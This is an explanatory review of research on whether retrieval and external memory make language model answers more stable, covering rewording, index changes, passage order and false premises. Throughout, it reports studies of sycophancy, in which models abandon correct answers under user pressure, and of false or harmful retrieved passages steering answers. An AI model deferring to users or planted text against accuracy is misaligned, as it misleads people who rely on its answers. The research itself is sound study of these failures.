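# Retrieval and external memory as a defence against unstable answers in language models

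## What makes a model's answers unstable, and what would an outside store change?

A large language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Many people now use these models to look up facts, but the answers are less stable than those in a reference book. A model may answer a question correctly and then, minutes later, answer it wrongly because the wording changed or somebody objected.

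One proposed remedy is to base answers on text outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. A system with external memory also saves notes from earlier conversations or tasks and reads them back later. Both fetch text from a store, meaning any collection of text outside the model. Whether a store makes answers more stable depends on why they vary.

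### How one answer can change

*Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (Fastowski and Kasneci, 2024) uses the example question "Who directed 2001: A Space Odyssey?" If a model answers "Stanley Kubrick" without access to documents or notes, that is its closed-book answer, and it is correct.

Rewording a question may be enough to make a model lose a correct answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite earlier work in which formatting changes that preserved the meaning moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That figure is extreme, but even the order of the options in a multiple-choice test can affect the answer.

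The answer can also change when the wording stays the same. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token. Above zero, the model makes a weighted random draw. At zero, it should always take the most probable token, but in practice it does not always do so. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models graded the same material repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3 per cent at temperature 1 to 2.8 per cent at zero, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. The changes that remained at zero were probably due to rounding and batching on the provider's servers. Some models ignore the setting altogether, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to its documentation as quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

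If the false sentence "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" comes before the question, it contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and the model has to go with either the sentence or its own answer.

A model's answer can also change when the user objects. Agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and how often it happens depends heavily on how the user objects. Gupta and colleagues compared a bare "are you sure?" with an objection that also named an alternative answer. Across three small open models, naming the alternative raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

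Models' answers can also shift gradually over a long conversation. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, starting from 100 questions that rest on a false premise. By turn 5, four commercial models from 2026 had endorsed the premise, or had missed it from the start, in 25 to 51 per cent of the conversations. By turn 25, the range was 65 to 97 per cent. The simulated user could never accept an argument, so it was harder to deal with than most real people, but a test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed much of the problem.

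### Weights and context

A model's answer draws on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers set during training, and whatever the model "knows" closed-book, without consulting documents, is stored somewhere in them. The context is the text given to the model when it answers: the instructions, conversation, question and any documents.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in their review *Externalization in LLM Agents*, explain why developers have moved knowledge from a model's weights to an external store. To change one fact in the weights, such as the name of a head of state, developers must retrain or edit the model, which risks disturbing something else. A fact spread over billions of parameters is also hard to inspect, whereas people can read, date and replace text in a store. The store also makes the model's task easier by turning recall into recognition. The model doesn't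 need to have memorised the director of a film if a passage with his name is in the context.

An external store could make a model's answers more stable by supplying the same encyclopaedia entry each time a question is asked. The answer should then depend less on wording, chance and the user's mood.

However, the Hitchcock sentence reached the model through its context, just as the user's objection did. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models defer to users as part of a general and mostly useful habit of revising answers in light of new text. They took questions that four current models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied its supposed source. A claim from a credible-looking outside source changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did, and the output of a lookup tool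 was especially effective. When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than the user's. A good passage therefore has a fair chance against an insistent user, but a false passage in a trusted store may do more damage than the user could.

### Inside a RAG system

The usual system has five steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

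1. Index. Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into passages and computes for each a list of numbers (a vector), such that passages on similar matters have similar vectors. The documents may already be false or out of date. A careless cut can also separate a director's name from the title of the film.
2. Query. The program turns the question into a vector too, sometimes after a model has rewritten it. Two wordings give two vectors, so a change of wording can become a change in the evidence. A mistaken premise ("Hitchcock's 2001") goes into the search along with everything else.
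3. Ranking. The system compares the vectors and keeps the closest few passages. It may then re-order them with a second model, a step known as reranking. Closeness is a matter of topic and not of truth: the sentence about Hitchcock is about as close to the question as the sentence about Kubrick.
4. Prompt. The system copies the chosen passages into the context. As Zhou and colleagues note, models make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt, so the right passage can be present and still have no effect.
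5. Answer. The model writes its reply from the passages and its weights together. It can misread a good passage, ignore it, or follow a bad one against its own correct knowledge.

With a fixed index and an exact search, the same query always returns the same passages. This removes one source of variation, but the last step is still a random draw.

### What an external memory adds

People usually choose the documents in a RAG index. In an external memory the system writes the entries itself, and this opens a second route for error. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark for mistakes in memory systems, describe the process as a chain of functions. From a conversation D, an extraction step E produces entries and an updating step U revises the memory M. For a question q, a retrieval step R selects entries and the assistant A answers:

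M = U(E(D)), answer = A(R(M, q), q)

Each function uses the output of the one before it, so a mistake in E can pass through all the others, and the score of the final answer does not show where the mistake began.

During extraction, a model reads the conversation and reduces it to short statements. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, but the system extracts "dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant gets a friend's name wrong and the user corrects it, but the new entry still contains the wrong name.

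The system then stores the statement as plain text, usually with some metadata such as a date. It may discard the surrounding conversation, including any doubts or jokes, and with it the means of telling whether the statement came from a document, the user or the model. A record of where a statement came from is called provenance.

When a later conversation touches on the subject, the system retrieves entries and inserts them into the context, much as a RAG system does with passages. It can retrieve the wrong entries or miss the right one, and then it behaves as though it had stored nothing.

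Finally, entries need maintenance. *MemFactory* (2026), a software framework for agent memory, has an updater that compares each new candidate with the existing entries and picks one of four operations: add, delete, update or leave alone. A wrong choice leaves an outdated fact in place or deletes a correct one. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a user reports that their health has worsened to "poor", but the memory still lists it as "good".

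Return to Kubrick. A user insists on Hitchcock, the model gives in, and the extraction step writes down "Hitchcock directed 2001". A month later a fresh conversation opens with that line in the context. What was a single lapse has become a lasting one, and the answer will now be very steady indeed. (Stored facts about the user can also make a model more agreeable in general, which is a separate problem.)

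### Four measures and ten questions

Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree when the same question comes twice, reworded or repeated, whether or not the answers are right. The other two measures compare answers before and after some addition to the context. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define them under other names:

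flip rate F = correct closed-book answers that become wrong ÷ all correct closed-book answers

repair rate R = wrong closed-book answers that become correct ÷ all wrong closed-book answers

Their experiments add pressure from a user for F and genuine evidence for R. A test of retrieval can use one added passage for both. In the invented example below, A is the right answer to every question, and B and C are wrong.

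| Question | Closed-book | Closed-book, reworded | With a retrieved passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | B |
| 5 | A | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B |
| 7 | B | B | A |
| 8 | B | B | A |
| 9 | B | B | B |
| 10 | B | C | B |

Closed-book accuracy is 6 out of 10. The model gives the same answer to both wordings of every question except 5 and 10, so consistency is 8 out of 10. With the passages, two of the six right answers become wrong (questions 4 and 6), a flip rate of 33 per cent, and two of the four wrong answers become right (questions 7 and 8), a repair rate of 50 per cent. Accuracy with the passages is therefore still 6 out of 10, so comparing only the two accuracy figures would miss the four answers that retrieval changed.

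The measures fit together in a simple way. If a is closed-book accuracy, accuracy after the addition is

a(1 − F) + (1 − a)R

and the store helps only if (1 − a)R is larger than aF. At 60 per cent accuracy the repair rate must be more than one and a half times the flip rate, which is exactly where the example breaks even. At 90 per cent it must be more than nine times the flip rate. The better the model is on its own, the cleaner the store has to be.

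Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the table, three of the eight agreeing pairs (questions 7, 8 and 9) agree on a wrong answer. A system with a store could reply "Hitchcock" to every wording of the film question, and so be consistently wrong, if the false passage ranks first each time.

A low flip rate is no safer as a goal by itself. A model that refuses every change has a flip rate and a repair rate of zero, so it never corrects its wrong answers to questions 7 to 10. Real models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's conflicting suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent, and the suggestion was correct in half of those cases. Ma and colleagues saw the same thing within one model when they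 trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, its flip rate fell by 32.9 points and its repair rate by 53.7. On questions about little-known entities, however, the same training improved both rates.

Shapira and colleagues hold that whether an update is reasonable depends on the evidence available at the time, which is a fair objection to scoring by truth at all. If a model adopts a rare error from a good reference work, it has flipped, but the update was reasonable. The flip still matters to a user who needs the right answer, which is a reason to report what kind of text caused it.

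### Evidence that answers move

The Kubrick example comes from a 2024 experiment on models that are now long out of date. Fastowski and Kasneci put 1,000 trivia questions to four models, kept the ones that each model answered correctly, and asked them again with a related false statement in the prompt. GPT-4o was right on 98.7 per cent of its questions when they added nothing, on 92.1 per cent after one false statement, and on 68.7 per cent after ten copies of it. LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, fell from 82.9 to 35.9 and then to 15.8 per cent. When the prompt asked for the "true" answer, GPT-4o was right on 81.0 per cent despite the ten copies. Repetition also made the models more certain of their wrong answers, so low confidence would have been a poor way to detect errors.

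Text can shift a model's position even when it makes no false claim about the question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's position, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same question again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its positions on political questions after reading long texts, but only 10.8 per cent after web research, in which it mostly read short excerpts. Blanking out the sentences closest to the topic did not reliably reduce the shifts, so often no single passage was responsible. Shifts of this kind are not flips, however, and these questions have no agreed right answer.

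Drift does not always grow without limit. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tracked how far the output of three open models departed from that of a reference model that kept to the user's goal. The gap levelled off over the conversation, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally narrowed it. The study measured adherence to a goal, not factual accuracy, but a periodic reminder is close to what an external memory supplies, so the result gives some reason to hope that such a memory could limit drift.

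Some answers change even when the prompt contains nothing new, as did 17 per cent of LLaMA-2-13B's correct answers in the 2024 experiment. To isolate the effect of added text, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each exchange twice, once with the user's objection and once with that line deleted, and counted only the difference. Across eleven frontier models and about 760,000 replays, this method separated many effects that much of the literature combines in a single "flip rate", which counts any change of answer.

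On moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Across all the models tested, a model's rank under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. On arithmetic, where answers can be checked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the sum. Under four of the six civil objections, 70 to 91 per cent of its replies showed fresh working, against 15 per cent in the control, and most of those replies ended up right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A flip rate that ignores the direction of the change would count both models as yielding.

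Testing a store requires the same control. Suppose that in the ten-question example, asking again without a passage would have turned one of the six right answers wrong. The passages would then account for a flip rate of 17 per cent, not 33. The repair rate attributed to retrieval should likewise exclude wrong answers that a plain repeat would have corrected.

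## Does retrieval keep answers the same when the wording or the index changes?

A language model may complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences like these to introduce this inconsistency, which retrieval ought to reduce. A retriever can only choose among existing passages, so a change of phrasing should affect it less than it affects the model that writes the answer.

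### Two conditions for a steady answer

Hagström and colleagues state the argument as two conditions. Let F be the fact in question, T the wording, R the retrieved passages and O the answer. An ideal retriever satisfies

R ⊥ T | F

which means that R is independent of T, given F. For any one fact, the wording makes no difference to which passages come back. The step from passages to answer should satisfy

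O ⊥ T | R, F

so that, for a given fact and given passages, the wording makes no difference to the answer either.

If both conditions hold, the wording drops out altogether. The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible sets of passages:

P(O | T, F) = Σ P(O | R, T, F) × P(R | T, F)

The condition on answers removes T from the first factor, and the condition on passages removes it from the second. This leaves P(O | F), which depends only on the fact. In the film example, "Who directed 2001?" and "2001 was the work of which director?" would have to retrieve the same passages, and the model would have to answer from them in the same way.

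Steady answers may be wrong. A system can also give them without meeting the condition on passages, because two wordings may fetch different articles that both name Kubrick. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee identical answers either. If a model outputs "Kubrick" 90 per cent of the time and "Hitchcock" 10 per cent, whatever the wording, both conditions can hold, but two replies will still disagree 18 per cent of the time by chance.

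### The 2023 experiment

Hagström and colleagues tested the argument on ParaRel, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Each fact links a subject to an object (Redpath, place of death, Edinburgh), and several templates express the same link in different words. They first removed duplicates and ambiguous entries, such as a games console attributed to both Sony and Nintendo. The cleaned version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts. For each relation, the models chose from a fixed list of answers.

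The retrieval system, Atlas, fetched 20 Wikipedia passages for each sentence and passed them to a second component, the reader, which filled in the blank. Its smaller version, Atlas-base, has 330 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The comparison models included Meta's first LLaMA family, which answered without retrieved passages. The last three rows of the table come from experiments that used the same passages for every wording of a fact.

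| System | Consistency | Accuracy on the standard wording | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-base, closed-book | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base with retrieval | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base, same relevant passages | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Atlas-base, same passages about another subject | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
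| Atlas-base, same random passages | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Retrieval raised the consistency of Atlas-base from 0.60 to 0.74, slightly above that of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Atlas-base answered 80 per cent of the standard sentences correctly, but it was right on every wording for only 42 per cent of the facts (last column), about the same as LLaMA.

Hagström and colleagues compared the passages Atlas retrieved for each pair of wordings of the same query. On average, 51 per cent of the passages were the same and 58 per cent came from the same Wikipedia pages, while searches about different subjects shared about 1 per cent. Rewording therefore changed which passages Atlas retrieved, but it probably did less harm than these figures suggest, because two different passages can state the same fact.

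They then took the passages fetched for one wording and supplied them with all the others, so any remaining disagreement had to come from how the model read the passages. Consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.79, which means that fixing the passages removed only 5 of the 26 points of disagreement. The condition on answers clearly failed, and in this system that failure caused most of the disagreement.

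With irrelevant passages, consistency and accuracy fell to about their closed-book levels. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that any unchanging text in the context steadies the model. The reader model seems to have made little use of the passages and relied on information stored in its weights.

Grammar may explain some of the inconsistency that remained with good passages. Every model was less consistent when a template or an answer produced awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". The reader was also less consistent when it chose a candidate other than the one that appeared most often in the passages. Some facts may have been harder for both the search and the reader.

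The size of the benefit from retrieval is uncertain, as Hagström and colleagues acknowledge. Atlas had learned to answer with retrieved passages, so removing them put it at a disadvantage. The fairest comparison would be with a copy of Atlas trained on the same data without retrieval, but its developers had not released one. Two other closed-book models of roughly Atlas's size, T5-base and BERT-large, scored 0.59 and 0.60, which makes the gap more believable, but their training also differed from Atlas's. The comparison with LLaMA has the same problem, and fill-in-the-blank sentences suit models of LLaMA's type less well. All the results come from one benchmark built from templates.

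### Search and reading in later systems

Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, made a similar separation with ordinary questions and a later model, Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model reworded each question, and the system fetched five Wikipedia passages for each version. They switched off random sampling so that random variation would not be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Another model judged whether two answers conveyed the same information.

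They measured consistency in three places. End-to-end consistency lets each wording fetch its own passages. Generator consistency gives every wording the passages fetched for the original question. Retriever consistency compares the sets of passages A and B by their Jaccard overlap:

overlap = passages in both A and B ÷ passages in A or B or both

Two sets of five passages that share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 43 per cent. If they share two, the overlap is 2/8, or 25 per cent.

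| Question set | End-to-end consistency (%) | Generator consistency (%) | Passage overlap (%) | Disagreement removed by using the same passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 77.8 | 88.5 | 32.5 | 48 |
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 62.5 | 71.9 | 46.0 | 25 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several facts needed) | 65.5 | 76.4 | 52.4 | 32 |
| MuSiQue (several facts needed) | 48.2 | 69.7 | 36.6 | 42 |
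| ELI5 (long answers) | 62.8 | 74.2 | 27.1 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2 | 68.2 | 38.9 | 32 |

The last column is calculated from the two consistency columns. On TriviaQA, for example, disagreement fell from 22.2 to 11.5 per cent, a reduction of 48 per cent. Changes in the passages therefore accounted for between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, compared with about a fifth in the Atlas experiment. More than half of the disagreement remained on every question set when the passages were identical.

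The effect of the search is clearest when the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, are split by how much the passages fetched for different wordings overlap. Where the overlap was below 20 per cent, end-to-end consistency was 41.5 per cent, and supplying the same passages for each wording raised it by 25.5 points. Where the overlap was above 50 per cent, consistency was already 64.9 per cent, and supplying the same passages added only 4.3 points. Hagström and colleagues had found only a weak correlation, about 0.15, between the consistency of the search and that of the answers. One possible reason is that Atlas used 20 passages, so the right answer was more likely to be in both sets.

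Rewording the questions barely changed average accuracy. On TriviaQA, the right answer appeared in 74.0 per cent of replies to the original questions and 73.3 per cent of replies to the reworded ones. Even so, a user who rephrased a question could get a different answer.

Rewording a question can change its meaning, however. In one example from Hamman and colleagues, "What nationality was Person X?" became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?", which may have a different answer. For the short-answer sets, they therefore showed the rewording model the correct answer and told it to keep that answer valid. With this safeguard, accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 37.0 to 36.4 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell to 27.4 per cent, and a consistency test would have counted some changes in the question as instability in the system.

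Some disagreement between answers remains even when the passages are identical, and it comes from the model itself, so Hamman and colleagues trained the model to answer more consistently across wordings. Their method, Con-RAG, has the model write several answers to each of six wordings of a question. It rewards each answer according to its average similarity to the answers for the other wordings, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For short questions, they added a second reward for matching the correct answer.

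On TriviaQA, end-to-end consistency rose from 77.8 to 91.3 per cent, and exact-match accuracy, which requires the whole reply to match a reference answer, rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Training on TriviaQA also rewarded accuracy, so it is hard to credit the accuracy gain to agreement alone. Training on the two long-answer sets, ELI5 and Natural Questions, rewarded only agreement. On ELI5, consistency rose from 62.8 to 72.7 per cent and judged accuracy from 74 to 78 per cent. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent, but accuracy fell from 61 to 59 per cent.

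A reward for agreement is equally high whether the matching answers are right or wrong. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than one whose answers vary. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, partly to stop it from converging on bland, uninformative answers that agree with each other.

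Their experiments have no closed-book condition, so they show where inconsistency arises in a system with retrieval, but not whether retrieval made the model more consistent. The 2023 experiment is still the more direct evidence on that question, although it used a much weaker system.

### The same passages in a different order

Jaccard overlap ignores order, so two wordings of a question can retrieve the same five passages and score 100 per cent even if the model receives those passages in a different order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable-RAG* that a different order alone can change the answer.

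In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received five passages, at least one of which contained the answer, in different orders out of a possible 120. Over 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, reordering produced a wrong answer at a rate of 50.8 per cent even when the passage with the answer always came first. The rate was 85.5 per cent when that passage came fourth. The whole context was under 1,000 tokens, so the tendency of models to neglect the middle of very long prompts does little to explain these errors.

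These rates don't measure how often users would typically see errors. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the passages for seven trained or adjusted systems, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.7 points, depending on the system and question set. The results probably differ because the success rate counts answers that rearrangement can break, while in average accuracy, answers that improve offset answers that get worse.

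The change in the answer develops across the model's layers, the series of steps through which it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an internal state. The states for different orders were mixed together in the early layers but separated into clusters in the deeper ones. Orders in the same cluster usually led to the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues use these clusters to train the model. They run each training question with the passages in all 120 orders, group the model's final internal states, and generate one representative answer from each group. If some orders lead to the right answer and others to a wrong one, they train the model to prefer the right one. If every answer is wrong and the passages do not contain the right one, they train it to prefer "I don't know".

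This helped, but much of the sensitivity remained. The success rate of reordering fell from 50.8 to 28.3 per cent when the useful passage came first, and from 85.5 to 72.6 per cent when it came fourth. In a separate test with another retriever, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 40.8 to 48.1 per cent, and was still 47.2 per cent after a random shuffle.

The condition on passages must therefore cover their order as well as their content. A developer could sort every retrieved set by document number, for example, so that identical sets always arrive in the same order. But the most useful passage might then always come fourth, so the answer would be more stable but no better.

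### When the index grows

Both conditions describe a system with a fixed index, but real indexes change as crawlers add pages and engineers rebuild them. Answers can then change even though the model, prompt and question stay the same.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how answers change as a collection of web pages grows. They used an index in seven parts and gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the eight best documents from the first part, then from the first three, and finally from all seven. Each larger index contained the smaller ones, so a document could drop out of the top eight only if newly added ones displaced it.

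The main study used 400 questions from Natural Questions. The model answered each question twice at every index size. A second model, which was not shown the index size or the correct answer, judged which answers meant the same thing. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered *Devastator* both times with the smallest index and *Executor*, a different ship, both times with the largest. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, it went from answering "unknown" both times to correctly answering Polly Walker both times.

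Answers from the smallest and largest indexes disagreed 21.125 per cent of the time. However, the system also disagreed with itself when nothing had changed, on 11.5 per cent of questions with the smallest index and 10.25 per cent with the largest, an average of 10.875. Ning and Li subtract this background to obtain the answer churn:

churn = 21.125 − 10.875 = 10.25 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval runs from 7.2 to 13.4 points. Without subtracting the disagreement that occurs when the index is unchanged, the effect of the new index would have looked twice as large. The subtraction matters even more when answers are compared by wording rather than meaning. Raw disagreement was then 81.2 per cent, of which 74.75 points were present without any change to the index.

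Churn is not the percentage of questions with a new answer. If p(y) is the probability of answer y with the old index and q(y) its probability with the new one, the expected churn on a question, counting only identical answers as agreement, is

½ Σ (p(y) − q(y))²

If the probability of "Kubrick" falls from 90 to 60 per cent and that of "Hitchcock" rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the churn is ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09, or 9 points, although each probability moved by 30 points. A complete switch, from 100 per cent "Kubrick" to 100 per cent "Hitchcock", scores 100. The measure therefore weights complete switches much more heavily than partial shifts.

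In the main study, nearly all the churn came from clean switches, where the two old answers agreed, the two new answers agreed, and neither old answer matched either new one. This happened on 40 of the 400 questions, which contributed 10 of the 10.25 points of churn.

Exact-match accuracy fell by only 1.5 points over the same change. In 800 paired comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 started to match, a net loss of 12. Another 155 moved between two different answers that both failed to match, which cannot affect the accuracy figure at all. (A long reply that contains the right answer also fails an exact match, so not all of these were wrong.)

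The result also appeared in two smaller tests, though its size varied. On 200 TriviaQA questions, churn was 2.1 points while accuracy rose by 1.25. On 100 of the original questions with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, churn was 8.75 points while accuracy rose by 3, a gain that could be due to chance.

Some changes were improvements, as with Polly Walker, and others came from vague questions. When the question asked for the top three in the Grand National without giving a year, the system named the horses from 2013 with the smallest index and those from 2019 with the larger ones. These answers may both be correct, because the index in effect determined which year's race the system described.

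On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents stayed the same between the smallest and largest index, yet almost 79 per cent of the answer pairs agreed. Different documents may have contained the same facts. The prompt also allowed the model to use its own knowledge, so some answers may have depended little on the documents.

The setting was unfavourable to retrieval. The index was a general web crawl, and the model was more accurate with no documents than with the largest index (17.6 against 15.1 per cent on Natural Questions, and 68.25 against 63.75 per cent on TriviaQA). A carefully chosen collection might produce less churn. Ning and Li also followed only one sequence of expansions with one family of models, so their figures are not a general rate for growing indexes. Still, they sensibly advise developers to treat a rebuilt index like a new version of the model, collect at least two answers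 per question before and after the rebuild, and inspect the clean switches by hand.

### Asking twice with and without retrieval

Retrieval might still steady an answer when neither the wording nor the index changes. Ning and Li's design tests this directly, because the model also answered every question twice without documents, but they report no overall rate of disagreement between those paired answers. With retrieval, the paired answers disagreed 11.5 per cent of the time when the model used one part of the index and 10.25 per cent when it used all seven. Their other figures imply 11.0 per cent for three parts.

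The 40 questions with clean switches allow a rough comparison between closed-book answers and answers from the three-part index. Ning and Li selected these questions for steady answers with the smallest and largest indexes, so including those two conditions would make the comparison unfair. They did not use the closed-book or three-part index answers to select the questions. The two closed-book answers agreed on 29 of the 40 questions, and the two answers from the three-part index agreed on 28.

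That is no evidence that retrieval made repeated answers steadier, but 40 questions chosen for their instability are not enough to show whether it did. The judging model compared every pair of answers to each question, including the closed-book pairs, so the missing closed-book rate for all 400 questions should be easy to calculate from the study's data.

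## Does good evidence stop a model from giving in to a false premise or an insistent user?

A user can introduce an error before or after the model answers. The question "Why did Hitchcock film *2001* in England?" contains a false premise, so the error is present before the system searches for anything. In other cases, the model correctly names Stanley Kubrick as the director, and the user then objects that it was Hitchcock and may keep repeating the claim.

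If a question contains a false premise, a retrieved passage about the film could give the model grounds to correct it. This fails if the search returns text with the same mistake, or if the model accepts the premise despite the passage. If the user disputes a correct answer, a passage gives the model something to rely on besides its own earlier statement. The model may still give in because it weighs the objections more heavily than the passage, or because the user claims to have evidence too.

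### False premises in health questions

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) varied both the premise and the evidence. They used 49 questions about medical treatments, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other conditions. Human assessors had already marked documents on each question as helpful (in line with the medical consensus) or harmful (contrary to it).

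Each question came in three versions. One neutral version was "Can dupixent treat eczema?", to which the correct answer is yes. In the version with a right premise, the user said their doctor had told them it could and asked how it worked. In the version with a wrong premise, the user said they had heard this claim but did not believe it. For treatments that do not work, the researchers swapped the two templates, so the doctor's claim became the wrong premise.

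Six models answered every version, first without a document and then with one document at a time. Another model judged whether each reply reached the correct conclusion. The table gives the percentage of correct replies on the 27 questions that were not about COVID-19.

| Model | No document, right premise | No document, wrong premise | Helpful document, right premise | Helpful document, wrong premise | Harmful document, right premise | Harmful document, wrong premise |
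|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 66.7 | 97.4 | 93.0 | 50.9 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 47.4 | 36.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 63.0 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 32.0 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.6 | 51.8 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 | 74.1 | 55.5 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6 | 59.2 | 95.2 | 89.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 |

Without a document, every model was less accurate with a wrong premise than with the right one, by an average of 20 points. A helpful document cut that gap to between 4 and 5 points and raised average accuracy with a wrong premise from about 60 to 92 per cent. A harmful document left a gap of about 15 points and made answers much less accurate with either premise.

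On the COVID-19 questions, four of the six models given a helpful document did better with the wrong premise than with the right one. GPT-5 was correct 95.8 per cent of the time with the wrong premise and 86.0 per cent with the right one. These results contradict Amirshahi and colleagues' description of a constant order, with the right premise best and the wrong premise worst. Models may have had extra training against well-known COVID-19 misinformation, which would leave less for a document to correct.

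The figures without a document are rough because each comes from only 27 answers. For GPT-4.1's 66.7 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 85 per cent. Also, when a treatment did not work, the template gave the wrong premise a doctor's authority, so some of the effect may come from that authority rather than from the user.

More importantly for retrieval, the researchers chose the documents themselves, so a user's wrong premise could change how a model read a document but not which document it received.

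### Fifty myths and three kinds of user

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular claims about psychology, such as that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, were true. The prompt either gave the claim alone or put "I'm very sceptical of" or "I truly believe" in front of it. In the retrieval condition, the models also received the best match from a keyword search of a general collection of web passages.

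Given the claim without a passage, GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent of the myths, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 22 per cent, and Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each accepted 8 per cent. Retrieval generally reduced these rates. Llama 4's fell to zero, but Gemini's rose to 10 per cent, an increase from four myths to five.

Without retrieval, the models generally accepted the most myths when the user believed them and the fewest when the user was sceptical. Koopman and Zuccon found that the answers were far less sensitive to the user's stance with retrieval. They give percentages only for the neutral version, so it is hard to say how much less sensitive the answers were.

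A further test suggests why the stance lost its influence. The researchers replaced the retrieved passage with one that a model had written either to debunk the myth or to defend it. When the passage debunked the myth, three models accepted none of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 8 per cent. When it defended the myth, Llama-3.3 accepted 65 per cent, Gemini 51 per cent, GPT-4o 41 per cent and Llama 4 only 4 per cent. For most of the models, the passage influenced the answer more than the user did, and it could lead them to accept a myth as well as reject one.

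The study is small, with fifty claims and one passage per claim. Some of the "myths" are also debatable, including the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm. The search used the bare claim whichever user was asking, so "I truly believe" never entered the query. As in the health study, the user's stance could affect only how the model read the passage.

### When the search repeats the mistake

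In a deployed system, the user's wording usually enters the query, along with any false premise it contains. Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, calls the result premise-confirming retrieval and illustrates it with the question "What are the health benefits of eating glass?"

1. The question takes for granted that eating glass has health benefits.
2. The system turns the whole question into a search query, including the premise.
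3. The search ranks passages by similarity, so text that mentions both eating glass and health benefits comes near the top. It may be satire, a metaphor or an account of a discredited belief.
4. The model drafts an answer from these passages and may list some benefits.
5. If the system then checks the draft against the passages, they agree, and the check approves the error.

The user now sees an answer with sources attached, which is probably more convincing than the same answer without them.

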